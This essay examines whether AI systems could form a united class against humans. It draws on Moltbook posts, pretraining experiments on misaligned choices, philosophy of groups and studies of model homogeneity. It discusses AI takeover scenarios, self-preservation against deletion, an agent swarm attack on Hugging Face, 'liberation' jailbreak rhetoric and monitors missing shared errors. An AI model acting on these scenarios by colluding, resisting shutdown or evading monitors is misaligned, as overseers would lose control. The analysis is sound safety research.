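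Anti-human posts were rare on Moltbook. They made up 0.43% of posts before a security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours, and 0.06% afterward, when people had to reconnect their agents. By comparison, 17.2% of posts before the breach used the phrase "my human", partly because the site's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

The clearest slogan of solidarity in Li's data, "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", appeared in 118 identical posts, all from accounts with very irregular timing. Karma is the site's score for popular posts, so these posts seem to have been a scheme for trading upvotes.

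Li's percentages are rough. An agent can post irregularly because its owner's laptop was closed, and one that posts on schedule may still be following a personality its owner wrote. The account behind the first anti-human post was in the ambiguous middle range, and interest in such posts might have faded even without the shutdown. Li uses the shutdown as the main check on the timing method, but describes it inconsistently. In one part of the paper, human-influenced agents return first because their owners had to reconnect them, while in another, autonomous agents return first because they needed no reconnecting. The study makes it hard to treat the manifestos as spontaneous, but it doesn't prove that a person dictated each one.

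The agents showed little solidarity with each other. When one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on one of the first's posts in only about 1% of cases, whereas Li puts the usual figure in human social networks at 20–30%. Nearly 94% of comments were direct replies to a post, with no conversation below them. *Welcome to Moltbook*, by the blogger thezvi, listed the most popular posts a few days after the launch. They included several promotions for cryptocurrencies, posts by two agents that claimed to rule the others, and one that asked everyone to stop being so grandiose and help people.

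Larger studies found more than spam. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 361,605 posts from the site's agents and found that 20.1% were about AI identity, consciousness or memory, though these made up only 9.7% of the topics. An interest in what AIs are might be a first step towards seeing other AIs as one's own kind, but it is a small one, since people can discuss human nature for years without feeling closer to other people. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers over 4 million posts, found several of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as a few posts getting most of the attention and interest fading over time, but those patterns can appear in any crowd, whether or not its members want the same thing.

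At least one episode that looked like a rebellion may have come from excessive loyalty to a human user, perhaps with some direct human control, as Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* interpreted it. An agent devoted to its owner can behave strangely or even do harm without siding with other AIs.

### Stories as training data

Human prompting can explain why someone posted a manifesto, but the model still had to learn what a machine manifesto sounds like. It learned much of this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Predicting how a robot story continues requires learning what robots in stories usually do. Later, in post-training, developers teach the model to behave as a helpful assistant and often tell it that it is an AI. The worry is that the model then draws on what it learned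 about fictional AIs to infer how an AI should act.

A model would become loyal to other AIs in this way only if it learned that AI characters side with each other, applied that pattern to its own behaviour, and treated the real systems it deals with as characters of the same kind. Post-training would also have to leave the tendency in place.

There is some evidence that behaviour learned early can resurface. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which presents data from the site, cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data and towards the kind of post that attracted upvotes. A forum that rewarded dramatic talk of revolution could therefore get more of it from agents with no grievance. The same paper cites work that identifies "liberation" rhetoric as a way to get round agents' safety rules, so talk of freeing AIs could be a practical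 risk even if no AI wants to be free.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether training on text about AI affects how models behave. The researchers trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model saw about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and only the material about AI differed between them.

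The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. They trained the remaining two on ordinary web text plus many artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One set of documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other showed AIs behaving well when faced with similar temptations. The documents included research papers, news articles, passages of science fiction and summaries of film plots.

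The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The researchers had written the artificial documents to match 2,671 of the questions, and held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

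| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the models choose misaligned actions less often, so ordinary writing about AI seems to have had a bad influence. Extra stories of bad AIs raised the rate a little on the matched questions but not on the new ones. Stories of good AIs had a much larger effect, lowering the rate on both sets of questions.

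Post-training reduced the differences without removing them. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on extra documents about good AIs. Even the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour early in training may make it easier to remove later. However, some other ways of adding the documents did cause lasting harm.

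The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from fiction, because the filter removed technical writing and news about AI as well as stories, and the artificial documents mixed all three. Research papers warning about AIs like Skynet might have contributed more to the effect than *The Terminator* did. Each training run was also too expensive to repeat several times, and results from small models answering multiple-choice questions may not apply to much larger models that can take actions.

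### Why misbehaviour isn't solidarity

Uprising stories could make models behave worse without making them more loyal to each other. The topics Tice and colleagues name include deception, seeking power, flattering users and deliberately doing badly on tests, but not siding with another AI.

One of their sample questions does involve another AI. A model designing its successor must choose between giving it the goals the developers specified and secretly making it serve the current model's goals. The second choice counts as misaligned, but a model that made it would be using its successor as a tool, much as Skynet uses its terminators. A model could therefore become more misaligned by this measure while caring less about other AIs.

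A model's loyalty to other AIs could also increase while the score improved. Training a model on thousands of stories about gentle AIs that always tell the truth and look after anyone in trouble might make it more honest with its users and also more reluctant to shut down another AI. If so, the documents that worked best in the experiment could carry a risk that its questions didn't measure.

It is also unclear what a model would learn from uprising stories as a whole. Training text can include both novels in which machines feud and summaries that leave the feuds out. A model that learned mainly from the summaries might expect machines to unite, while one that learned from the *Murderbot* books could learn that machines can't trust each other.

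Researchers could test this by adapting the same experiment to use two sets of stories with equal amounts of lying and power-seeking, one in which the machines protect each other and one in which they betray each other. If models learn solidarity from the stories, those trained on the first set should report another AI's wrongdoing less often than those trained on the second, even when both groups are equally honest about themselves.

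## Whether AI is a class, a group or only a category

The argument for a united revolt correctly assumes that people make, own and shut down AI systems. But this may show only that AIs are a category, a set of things that share a feature and need not be connected to one another, such as copper objects or people born on a Tuesday. A revolt needs a group, meaning agents who recognise one another as members and can act on that recognition.

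A chess engine on somebody's laptop searches for good moves. A customer-service chatbot tells people where their parcels are. A trading agent buys and sells shares for an investment firm. A thousand instances of one coding model repair software for a thousand customers. People made all of these systems and can switch them off, and a newspaper would call any of them AI.

### What the word "AI" names

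The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the term "category mistake" famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his best-known example, which The Philosophers' Magazine retells, a visitor to a university sees the libraries, laboratories and other buildings, then asks where the university is. He expects one more building, but the university consists of the things he has already seen and the way they work together. EBSCO's *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle* gives another of the book's examples, the belief that team spirit is real in the same way as the batters and fielders. Ryle used the idea to attack the view that the mind is a separate, non-physical thing that controls the body.

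A similar objection to the uprising story is that "AI" describes how something is made, while the story only works if the word refers to an agent with a will. Engineers make an AI by programming or training a machine to do things that seem to take intelligence. Wanting things isn't part of that description, yet people say that AI wants to be free, or wonder when AI will turn on us.

In Ryle's strict sense, a category mistake is worse than a falsehood. It combines words of the wrong types, so no discovery could make the sentence true. Someone who had examined the chess engine, the chatbot, the trading agent and all the coding instances, and then asked what AI itself wanted, would be making this kind of mistake. No further thing exists to do the wanting. (It isn't always a mistake to make "AI" the subject of a verb. AI can change the job market in the way that rust ruins a car, without having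 a will.)

Most claims about an uprising aren't confused in this way. "All the AIs will rebel together" makes sense, and "The Second Renaissance" shows roughly what it would look like. Even "AI wants us dead" would be true in the world of *The Terminator*, where one system controls the other machines. If we can describe a world in which a claim is true, then any error in applying it to our world is factual.

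The university is also an awkward example, because universities do act. They admit students, buy land and sue people, and they can do this because they have officers and rules. So looking for a collective agent behind many separate parts isn't always a mistake.

False generalisation is a more ordinary charge against the idea of a united AI revolt than category mistake, and it holds up better. The story relies on an inference from "people made all of these in a similar way" to "all of these want the same thing and will act on it together". Children conceived by IVF also share a way of being made, but nobody expects them to vote as a bloc. Unlike the category-mistake charge, which can be made without examining any AI system, this one depends on how AI systems are actually related and could turn out to be wrong.

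### A class that exists in fact

Karl Marx thought that workers could be a class before they knew it. Industry had put a large part of the population in a common situation, with common interests against their employers, but they became a class "for itself" only as they struggled together. Marx was struck that English workers sacrificed a good part of their wages to support their associations. This amazed economists, who thought the point of the associations was to raise wages.

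The coding instances look like an extreme case of Marx's working class, because they produce something that customers pay for and the company keeps all the money. But Marx counted common interests as part of being a class even at the first stage. Factory workers have a common interest in their wages because they have rent to pay and children to feed, so every wage cut takes something from them. The chess engine has an owner, but it is hard to say what the owner takes from it. Unless being owned frustrates something that a system wants or needs, AIs may not be a class in Marx's sense even at that first stage.

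Awareness of being in a class is a further step. The chess engine can't have it, because it represents pieces and squares and has no information about owners. A coding instance could write a fluent essay on Marx and explain which class it belongs to, but that would be weak evidence of class consciousness, since it could argue the employer's side just as fluently. Marx's English workers paid for their associations. The nearest equivalent would be a coding instance that accepted a worse result on its own task to help the chatbot because both were AIs.

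### Passengers at a bus stop

People can be in the same position without being a group. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre called such people a series, and used the idea to explain social class. The American philosopher Iris Marion Young applied the idea to women in *Le genre, structure sérielle*, the French translation of her article on gender. She wanted to talk about women as a collective without claiming that they all shared an identity or a set of attributes.

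Sartre's example is a queue for a bus. The passengers want the same bus and follow the same rules for waiting, but they have different reasons for travelling and may have nothing else in common. They are interchangeable, since it's an accident which of them is third in line. If the bus doesn't come, they may begin to form a group by complaining to each other, telling stories about earlier breakdowns, choosing someone to call the company or sharing a taxi.

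A series can have a large effect that nobody planned. Young gives the example of commuters who each drive to work and together cause a traffic jam. Similarly, if many trading agents responded to a falling price by selling, they could crash a market, and the crash might look from outside like a coordinated attack. Each agent would only have been doing its job, and none would need to detect the others.

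The idea of a series fits AI systems better than Marx's idea of a class does, though not perfectly. The coding instances are more interchangeable than passengers, because the company can send the next task to any of them. They also depend on the same data centres and the same decisions about when to retire the model. However, the members of a series are united by the objects they direct their actions towards, such as the bus. The chess engine doesn't direct any action towards its off switch, so it doesn't belong to a series in the way a passenger does.

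In *Identity Politics and the Problem of Essentialism* (2020), Anne-Sophie Sørup Nielsen argues that Young's solution is circular. Young defines the series of women partly by feminine objects, such as certain clothes and cosmetics, but we must already have some idea of women to know which objects are feminine. Nielsen also objects that the series has no clear limits, since plenty of people who wear make-up are not women.

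A series of AIs would have the same problem. If its members are everything that runs on a computer and that people can switch off, it includes payroll software and video games. To leave those out, we would have to say what makes something an AI, which brings us back to how people made it.

Nielsen also reports Young's observation that women usually form groups more specific than "women", in response to particular local problems. The same would probably be true of AIs. If a company announced that it would soon delete the coding model, that model's instances would share a problem, at least if they wanted the model to continue. The chess engine and the chatbot would not have that problem.

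Still, Young had a good reason not to treat people only as individuals. If we ignore what people's positions have in common, she argues, we tend to explain each person's disadvantage by her own choices or someone else's bad attitude, and we miss the rules and institutions that produce it. If AI systems turn out to be moral patients, a practice such as deleting old models could harm many of them in the same way. Someone could object to the practice for that reason without believing that the AIs felt any loyalty to each other.

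### Which AIs could act as one

News reports often say that one ethnic group has attacked another. In *Ethnicity without groups*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker uses the word groupism for the habit behind such reports, which is to treat categories such as Serbs and Croats as if they were actors with their own interests and purposes. He points out that scholars have become wary of talking about the working class this way but still do it with ethnic groups.

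According to Brubaker, the main actors in ethnic conflicts are usually organisations, such as states, political parties, armed bands, churches and newspapers. The IRA claimed to act for Irish Catholics, but the organisation itself had the members, money and weapons. In the Romanian city of Cluj, nationalist politicians kept up a bitter conflict after the fall of communism, yet Brubaker found that Hungarian and Romanian residents generally showed little cohesion as groups. He allows for exceptions, such as riots that many people join more or less spontaneously.

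Other scholars dispute how much of this cohesion is temporary. Ruane and Todd, in *The roots of intense ethnic conflict may not in fact be ethnic*, criticise both the view that ethnic ties produce deep solidarity and the view that ethnic feeling is changeable and even superficial. But on either view, an organisation is distinct from the people it claims to represent.

Brubaker also notes that a category of people can be the target of organised action much more easily than it can carry out such action. This is especially clear with AI. A government could ban the chess engine, the chatbot, the trading agent and the coding model with a single law, but the systems have no comparable way of acting against the government. If the trading agent broke the law on Monday and a coding instance damaged a customer's files on Tuesday, a newspaper could truthfully report that AI had caused two disasters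 in two days. The report would suggest one culprit, but investigators would need to look at two systems, two companies and two sets of instructions.

Some groups act as one, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain what this requires in *Group Agency* (2011). Any agent needs beliefs about the world, aims, and the ability to act on those beliefs to pursue its aims. A group can have these if its members are organised so that the group as a whole forms judgements and acts on them. A company or a court can do this, but people who merely share a trait, such as being born on a Tuesday, can't.

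Even members who want to act together may struggle to form a consistent view. Suppose three AIs agree to rebel only if people are about to shut them down and a rebellion would succeed. The first AI believes both things. The second believes that the shutdown is coming but that a rebellion would fail, and the third believes that a rebellion would succeed but that no shutdown is coming. A majority thinks the shutdown is coming and a majority thinks a rebellion would succeed, but a majority also thinks the conditions for rebelling haven't both been met. The AIs need a rule for settling such cases, and they all have to follow it even when they disagree with the result.

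The chess engine, the chatbot and the trading agent have no shared picture of the world and no way of forming one. The thousand coding instances are harder to judge because they use the same weights, so they will often reach the same conclusion from the same information. But they don't form a group agent while each works alone for its own customer.

That could change if the company connected them. One instance could divide up a large project, others could do the work and review it, and all of them could share a record of progress, much as the Claude agents collaborated on Fermat's Last Theorem. Such a team might well pass List and Pettit's test, and it could be dangerous if its aims went wrong. But it would be a coding team with one project, and the chatbot would not be a member. An AI can also be part of a group agent made up mostly of people, as the trading agent already is at the investment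 firm.

### Whether people could make AIs into a group

Groups often begin as categories. People who had little to do with each other have become a group because someone in power treated them the same way, so AIs could become one too. Brubaker's work supports this reply as well as the criticism of groupism. His *Beyond identity* argues that the labels outsiders impose can have coercive force, and that politicians sometimes succeed in turning mere categories into exclusive groups.

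One of Brubaker's examples in *Ethnicity without groups* is the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA). In the late 1990s, when it was small and badly equipped, the KLA stepped up its attacks on Serb policemen to provoke the government into massive reprisals, from which civilians suffered most. As the violence continued, both Albanians and Serbs in Kosovo became more united, and the KLA gained recruits and money. Brubaker concludes that the violence produced this unity rather than resulting from it, though he adds that the KLA could build on the legacy of earlier conflicts.

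If one misaligned system did serious damage, governments might respond by ordering the deletion of every advanced AI. People readily judge all AIs by one, which makes such a response more likely. A chatbot that tracked parcels and had never objected to the work would then be in the same danger as the system that did the damage, like the contented robots in "The Second Renaissance".

For this to produce a group, though, the AIs would have to know about the treatment and mind it. Each would also have to think of itself mainly as an AI, rather than as one company's assistant or a member of a team that includes people. It would need to find other AIs that saw themselves the same way, and tell them from a person or a monitoring system posing as one. The AIs would then need a way to make decisions together. The example systems differ a great deal in how many of these conditions they could meet.

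| System | Could it think of itself as an AI? | Could it contact other AIs? | What carries over between tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | Nothing about how people treat it |
| Customer-service chatbot | Yes, if it runs on a language model | Only if its company gives it the means | Any records the company lets it read |
| Trading agent | Not if it only processes prices | Perhaps only by moving prices | Its holdings and past trades |
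| Coding instances | Yes | Yes, if they share files or messages | Notes and code in shared files |

Memory matters because groups usually form around a history. Bus passengers who have waited in the rain many times organise more quickly than those who have waited once. An AI instance that remembers nothing after a conversation would meet every injustice as if it were the first. But a developer could train the next model on text about how people treated the last one, giving it a history it hadn't lived through, as people get when they learn about the past from their parents.

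Bad treatment can also divide the members of a category. Nielsen observes that people in a group that faces discrimination may feel a pressing need to show that they are different from the others, and that some women hear "you are not like other girls" as a compliment. If one AI system caused a general crackdown, a chatbot could try to prove that it was nothing like that system, perhaps by helping the authorities find similar ones, even if it thought the crackdown was unfair.

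Brubaker argues that a group's unity tends to fade as everyday interests return, unless something keeps it going. A short emergency might therefore unite some AIs without making them a lasting class. People would have a good deal of influence over whether AIs united. If the law punished only the system that did the damage, a chatbot would have no new reason to side with that system.

### The people against the AIs

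People who already divided the world into humans and AIs would find it easiest to treat all AIs alike. The economist Robin Hanson accuses many people who worry about AI of "othering" AIs, or fearing them as outsiders because they are different. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) explains the accusation and partly defends the people accused.

In Carlsmith's reconstruction, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and take property, and because they think AIs' values are more likely to lead to a worthless future. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, so he regards the extra fear as mere partiality towards our own side. He expects developers to design AIs for roles that people now fill, which would make the AIs think and act roughly as people do, and he expects laws and social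 pressure to restrain them. He also argues that human values have changed enormously over the centuries, mostly without much reasoning, and will go on changing, so our descendants could seem as alien to us as any AI.

Carlsmith replies that it can be right to fear someone for being different. If Bob likes murdering people and you don't, you have a good reason to keep him away from power. Drawing distinctions isn't wrong in itself either, since anyone who thinks it is fine to own a laptop but not a slave must see an important difference between them. He adds that the most worried people, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, are generally willing to care about AIs' welfare and don't hold being made of silicon against them.

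He also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the human economy will have values like ours. Laws that protect people from violence might not restrain AIs that held most of the military power. But he shares some of Hanson's unease about controlling what future minds will value.

This is a good defence against the charge of prejudice. But a fear of AIs can be reasonable and still rest on a false belief that they are all on the same side. Barnett raises this point in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He reads Hanson as also denying that AIs would naturally unite against people, and thinks Hanson is probably right.

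Barnett compares AIs to smart people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they all joined together. They don't, because they have different aims and mostly don't think of themselves as one group. He expects future struggles for power to divide people and AIs along other lines.

From this he concludes that writers shouldn't treat many AIs, or even many copies of one model, as a single agent. He criticises a well-known takeover story in which the name "Alex" sometimes means one copy and sometimes all of them. He also argues that an AI that wanted to start a violent takeover would have to tell others about its plan, and any of them might disagree and expose it. Finally, he thinks an AI that developers had trained to catch deception by other AIs would have no strong reason to change sides just because it was an AI too.

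The comparison with smart people works well for the chess engine, the chatbot and the trading agent, which have even less in common than smart people do. It works less well for the thousand coding instances, because they all run the same model and one company could delete them all in an afternoon. If one instance decided that a takeover was a good idea, the others might well agree. Barnett is right that they would still be separate agents, but treating them as a single agent called Alex might predict their behavior fairly well.

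A commenter called Nick K. replies that Barnett is assuming there would be many robustly aligned AIs, meaning AIs whose good behaviour would hold up under pressure. Without them, he thinks, AIs might not form one coalition, but people might not notice the difference. That could well be true after a takeover, because people could lose everything if several misaligned AIs fought over the world, even if those AIs had never been on the same side.

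Before a takeover, however, divisions between AIs could matter a great deal. Even an AI with bad aims could report other AIs' plot, because the plotters' success would ruin its own chances of achieving those aims.

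## Whether AI systems have interests in common

Two AIs could each want to avoid deletion and still have no reason to help each other. The second step in the argument for a united revolt is that AIs have common interests, not just similar wants, and that those interests oppose human ones.

Two parties can want the same thing without having a common interest. The philosopher Immanuel Kant illustrated this with a joke in which King Francis I of France promises Emperor Charles V to want whatever Charles wants. Both rulers wanted Milan, and they fought wars over it.

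Francis and Charles had similar interests, which are interests of the same kind that each party holds separately. Each wanted Milan for himself, so Charles winning it did nothing for Francis. If both had wanted the plague to leave Milan, they would have had a common interest, because the same event would have satisfied both.

### Different goals, similar wants

According to a theory called instrumental convergence, AIs with very different goals will often want some of the same things. Suppose one AI is trying to prove a theorem and another is trying to sell as many shoes as possible. Neither can make progress after somebody switches it off, so each has a reason to stay on. Each would also get more done with more computing power and money to buy it. Survival and resources are called instrumental goals because they are useful for reaching other goals.

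In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that more power, autonomy and resources would help an AI whatever its goal was, an idea he credits to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. He argues that AIs seeking them would come into conflict with people. By the same reasoning, they would come into conflict with each other, because a chip that is busy with one AI's task can't do another's at the same time.

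AIs compete less over survival than over resources, since an AI that proves theorems and an AI that sells shoes can both keep running if there is enough hardware. Both have an interest in surviving, but they don't depend on each other, and the theorem prover's survival doesn't help the other AI sell shoes.

Similar interests can still produce a common interest for a while. If one company could switch off two AIs, each might gain from an attack that ended the company's control. In the same way, two kings who both wanted Milan might join forces to drive out its duke, then have to decide who got the city. They might settle that in advance, since parties with different goals can bargain, but each would be acting in his own interest.

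An instrumental reason to survive can also disappear. The theorem prover's only reason to keep running is to get the theorem proved. If a better prover took over, the old one could shut down without any loss to its goal.

### How different AIs could be

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question, because the term covers too many kinds of mind to be informative. He suggests that two AIs might be less alike than a human and a petunia. All humans share one basic brain design because we belong to a single species whose members have children together. He pictures every human who ever lived as a tiny dot in an enormous space of possible minds, and "AI" refers to nearly everything outside that dot.

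Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work, calls it a mistake to picture AIs as a strange tribe across the river and ask about its customs. It also points out that a claim about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a claim about at least one. The belief that AIs in general share an interest in overthrowing people is therefore much more doubtful than the belief that some AI will want to.

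The argument works well against anyone who thinks that two minds will want the same thing just because both are artificial. But the size of the space of possible minds doesn't tell us which ones people will build, and those could be much alike. A reader of MinibearRex's *The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012), a discussion thread about Yudkowsky's argument, asked about this smaller set, the AIs that our civilisation could invent in the near future.

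Current language models form a small cluster of similar AI systems, because several companies have trained them on much of the same text, with similar methods, to do the same job. People wrote most of that text, so a language model may well be more like a person than like a chess engine. The models could also be similar enough to each other to want the same things, even if AIs in general don't.

### How alike current models are

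Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with questions that have no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 questions. They used another program to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the responses were. A score of 1 means they are identical. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from rival companies sometimes used the same phrases. For example, an American and a Chinese model both described an iPhone case as "sleek, without compromising".

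These scores look less impressive after a re-analysis. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original paper compared its results with pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which have little in common. Any two metaphors about time will be fairly similar, even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when two answers to the same question expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8, a level the original paper treated as a sign of convergence. The original paper's pairs passed that level two or three times as often, so some effect remains, but neither team collected human answers for comparison.

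In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids the problem by counting single words. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, eight times each, asking them to name a tree, a tool, a vegetable and so on. When he asked for a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". When he asked for any word, 46% were "serendipity". He compared the models with American students who had listed examples in 20 of the same categories about two decades earlier. On average, the most common answer in a category accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. The comparison isn't exact because the students had a different task, but the gap is large.

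Models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models did worse than the best model alone.

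Some of this agreement would occur in any group, because people also fall for tempting wrong answers, so random choice is a low standard of comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a better comparison, with human forecasters. The forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

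The likeness seems to begin in pretraining. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) studied base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained as assistants. Given a plain request, the models compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm, but when the prompt cast them as assistants, they strongly preferred rivers and thieves. Parikh found that base models already tended to favour the answers most assistants give, and that training on example conversations made those answers far more common.

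Shared mistakes matter for safety even if the models have no interests. A model that monitors another may miss an error because it would have made the same one. This could look as if the monitor were deliberately hiding the other model's error.

### Whether alike answers mean alike interests

Models that give the same answers don't necessarily have the same interests. A model loses nothing by saying "oak", and no model gains when another says it. Countries were one of the few categories in which people agreed more than models did. Of the students in Parikh's comparison, 66% named the United States, where they lived. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France and Canada. The students' answers reflected the country they shared, and the models had no equivalent of a shared home.

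Models' preferences are evidence about whether they have interests in common. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred how much models valued different outcomes from their repeated choices between two outcomes. Larger models had more similar valuations, and the paper suggests that shared pretraining data may be a cause. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, models choose which of two people, companies or countries they trust more or would rather see gain influence. Parikh summarises the result as models ranking the world nearly identically.

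Different models seem to have quite different priorities when two good things conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to favour one value over another. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wanted a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing would halve costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and at least two of them disagreed significantly in over 220,000 cases. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency.

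Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to divide the models, so their results don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. Some of the disagreement may come from unclear or contradictory guidelines, which each model has to interpret. Still, models that agree about rivers and oaks can respond differently to a manager's dishonest request.

Preferences that really are alike could create a common interest, depending on what they are about. If ten models all want a cure for malaria, finding one would satisfy all of them, and most people too. If ten models each want more computing power for themselves, they are rivals, like Francis and Charles. So the more worrying possibility is that similar training gives many models the same goal for the world, and that people would hate the result. These models would have a common interest opposed to ours, but it would come from the goal itself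 and have little to do with their being AIs.

### Whose interests they are

Whether two AIs have a common interest depends on what counts as one AI. Suppose a company replaces a chat model with a new one that has the same name and personality, then deletes the old weights. If the interests belong to the weights, the deletion is a serious loss. If they belong to an instance, it may make little difference, because each instance would have stopped at the end of its conversation anyway. If they belong to the character that users talk to, that character may have survived intact.

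*This Is So Claude!* (2026), which studies how users recognise and become attached to an AI's character, suggests that a character's continuity may matter to them separately from the continuity of whatever carries it. An AI could also care about either kind of continuity. It might welcome a successor with the same manner but new weights if it identified with its character, or see that successor as an impostor if it identified with its weights.

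This affects even exact copies. A thousand instances of a model might all have the goal that a theorem be proved. The goal is impersonal, because it doesn't matter which instance succeeds. If one finds the proof, the goal is met for all of them. They have a common interest in the strictest sense, and any of them would have reason to give up its computing power to the instance closest to a proof.

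The thousand instances could each have the goal "that I keep running". They share the same weights and their goals have the same wording, but "I" refers to a different instance in each case. If a data centre has room for only one of them, their goals are incompatible. Making the instances more alike wouldn't resolve the conflict, because they are already identical.

A third goal, "that this model's weights survive", would unite the copies again, since one saved file would achieve it for all of them. But it would not unite them with AIs in general, because a different company's model might compete with them for the same storage.

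In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents gave up points on their own tasks to test techniques for others, according to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Drawing on work by Douglas and colleagues (2026) on AI identity, Cassel and colleagues suggest that these agents may have seen the whole swarm as their self. If so, they were helping themselves when they gave up points, as a person does when using one hand to protect the other. All members of the swarm would then mean the same thing by "I", so "that I keep running" would be a common interest. They wouldn't share that interest with a separate swarm, whose members would mean something else by "I".

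### Three AIs and four policies

A hypothetical example shows how easily the interests of AIs with different goals and owners can diverge. Prover belongs to a university and wants somebody to prove a certain theorem. Trader belongs to an investment firm and wants the fund it manages to grow. Tutor belongs to an education company and teaches children, but training has left it with a desire to keep running. All three use the same data centre, which has no spare capacity.

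The university hopes to replace Prover with a better theorem prover, and the firm plans to replace Trader and close its fund. Consider four policies:

- A ban on deletion, which requires owners to keep their present AIs running.
- More computing power for Trader.
- A right for every AI to refuse tasks.
- A merger of all three AIs into one system with Trader's goal.

| Policy | Prover | Trader | Tutor |
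|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deletion | Loses: the university can't afford a better prover | Gains: its fund stays open | Gains: it keeps running |
| More computing power for Trader | Loses: its search slows down | Gains | Loses: it is off for part of the day |
| Right to refuse tasks | Gains: it can stop timetabling lectures | Loses: AIs it hires can turn down work | Gains nothing: schools would cancel a tutor that refused to teach |
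| Merger under Trader's goal | Loses: nobody works on the theorem | Gains: the whole system works for its fund | Depends on whether the merged system is still Tutor |

None of the policies helps all three AIs. Tutor agrees with Trader about deletion and with Prover about computing power. Some of the AIs also agree with their owners. Prover and the university both want a better prover, and the investment firm would presumably welcome more computing power for Trader.

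The table would be different if the university had no better prover in mind. The ban on deletion would then benefit all three AIs, giving them a common interest that conflicted with some of their owners' plans. Whether AIs have common interests therefore depends partly on their circumstances, including the law, which could affect all of them at once.

### Legal protection

Legal protection is the best candidate for an interest that many different AIs would share. A rule against arbitrary deletion can protect many AIs at once, whereas giving a computer chip to one AI means another can't have it. Rights such as those Barnett proposes, to own property and make contracts, would also be useful for almost any goal. Prover could pay a mathematician to check a difficult step, Trader could invest on its own account, and Tutor could rent a server.

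If the law protected no AI, every AI that wanted something for itself might gain from changing the law. Goldstein thinks a civil war would most likely come about because states enslave AI systems, giving the AIs a powerful incentive to fight. He suggests AIs might begin with strikes, then pool money for projects that benefit them all, and later pay for their own police forces. He is writing about future AIs with human-level power, strategic skill and goals that conflict with ours, so his argument assumes the conflict with people that the second step is supposed to establish.

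Goldstein compares people and AIs in this situation to two ethnic groups in the same country. Brubaker's criticism of groupism applies to the comparison, because a shared reason to resent the law doesn't make the AIs one party. Goldstein allows that they might fight a guerrilla war without being well coordinated. He also expects their police forces to protect ordinary AIs from rogue AIs as well as rogue humans, so AIs would want some protection from each other.

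A government could also protect some AIs and not others. In one of Goldstein's scenarios, AIs get partial legal protection before they gain full legal status. Suppose a law protected only licensed models. A licensed trading agent might prefer to keep that law, because unlicensed competitors would have no right to keep what they earned. Members of medieval guilds had a similar reason to limit membership.

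Legal protection for AIs would harm some people's interests but serve others'. A company that owned a model would lose if the model gained rights, and people responsible for safety would find it harder to shut down a dangerous system. But a human shopkeeper who bought goods from an AI would want courts to enforce their contract as much as the AI did. Goldstein himself proposes letting AIs take part in democratic institutions to make war less likely.

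Even a good common interest may not lead AI systems to act together. If a law would protect every AI equally, each may prefer to let the others take the risk of campaigning for it.

### Whether current models have interests

The AIs in the examples so far want things only by assumption. Real models may not have interests at all. A car needs oil, but it doesn't matter to the car if the engine seizes up.

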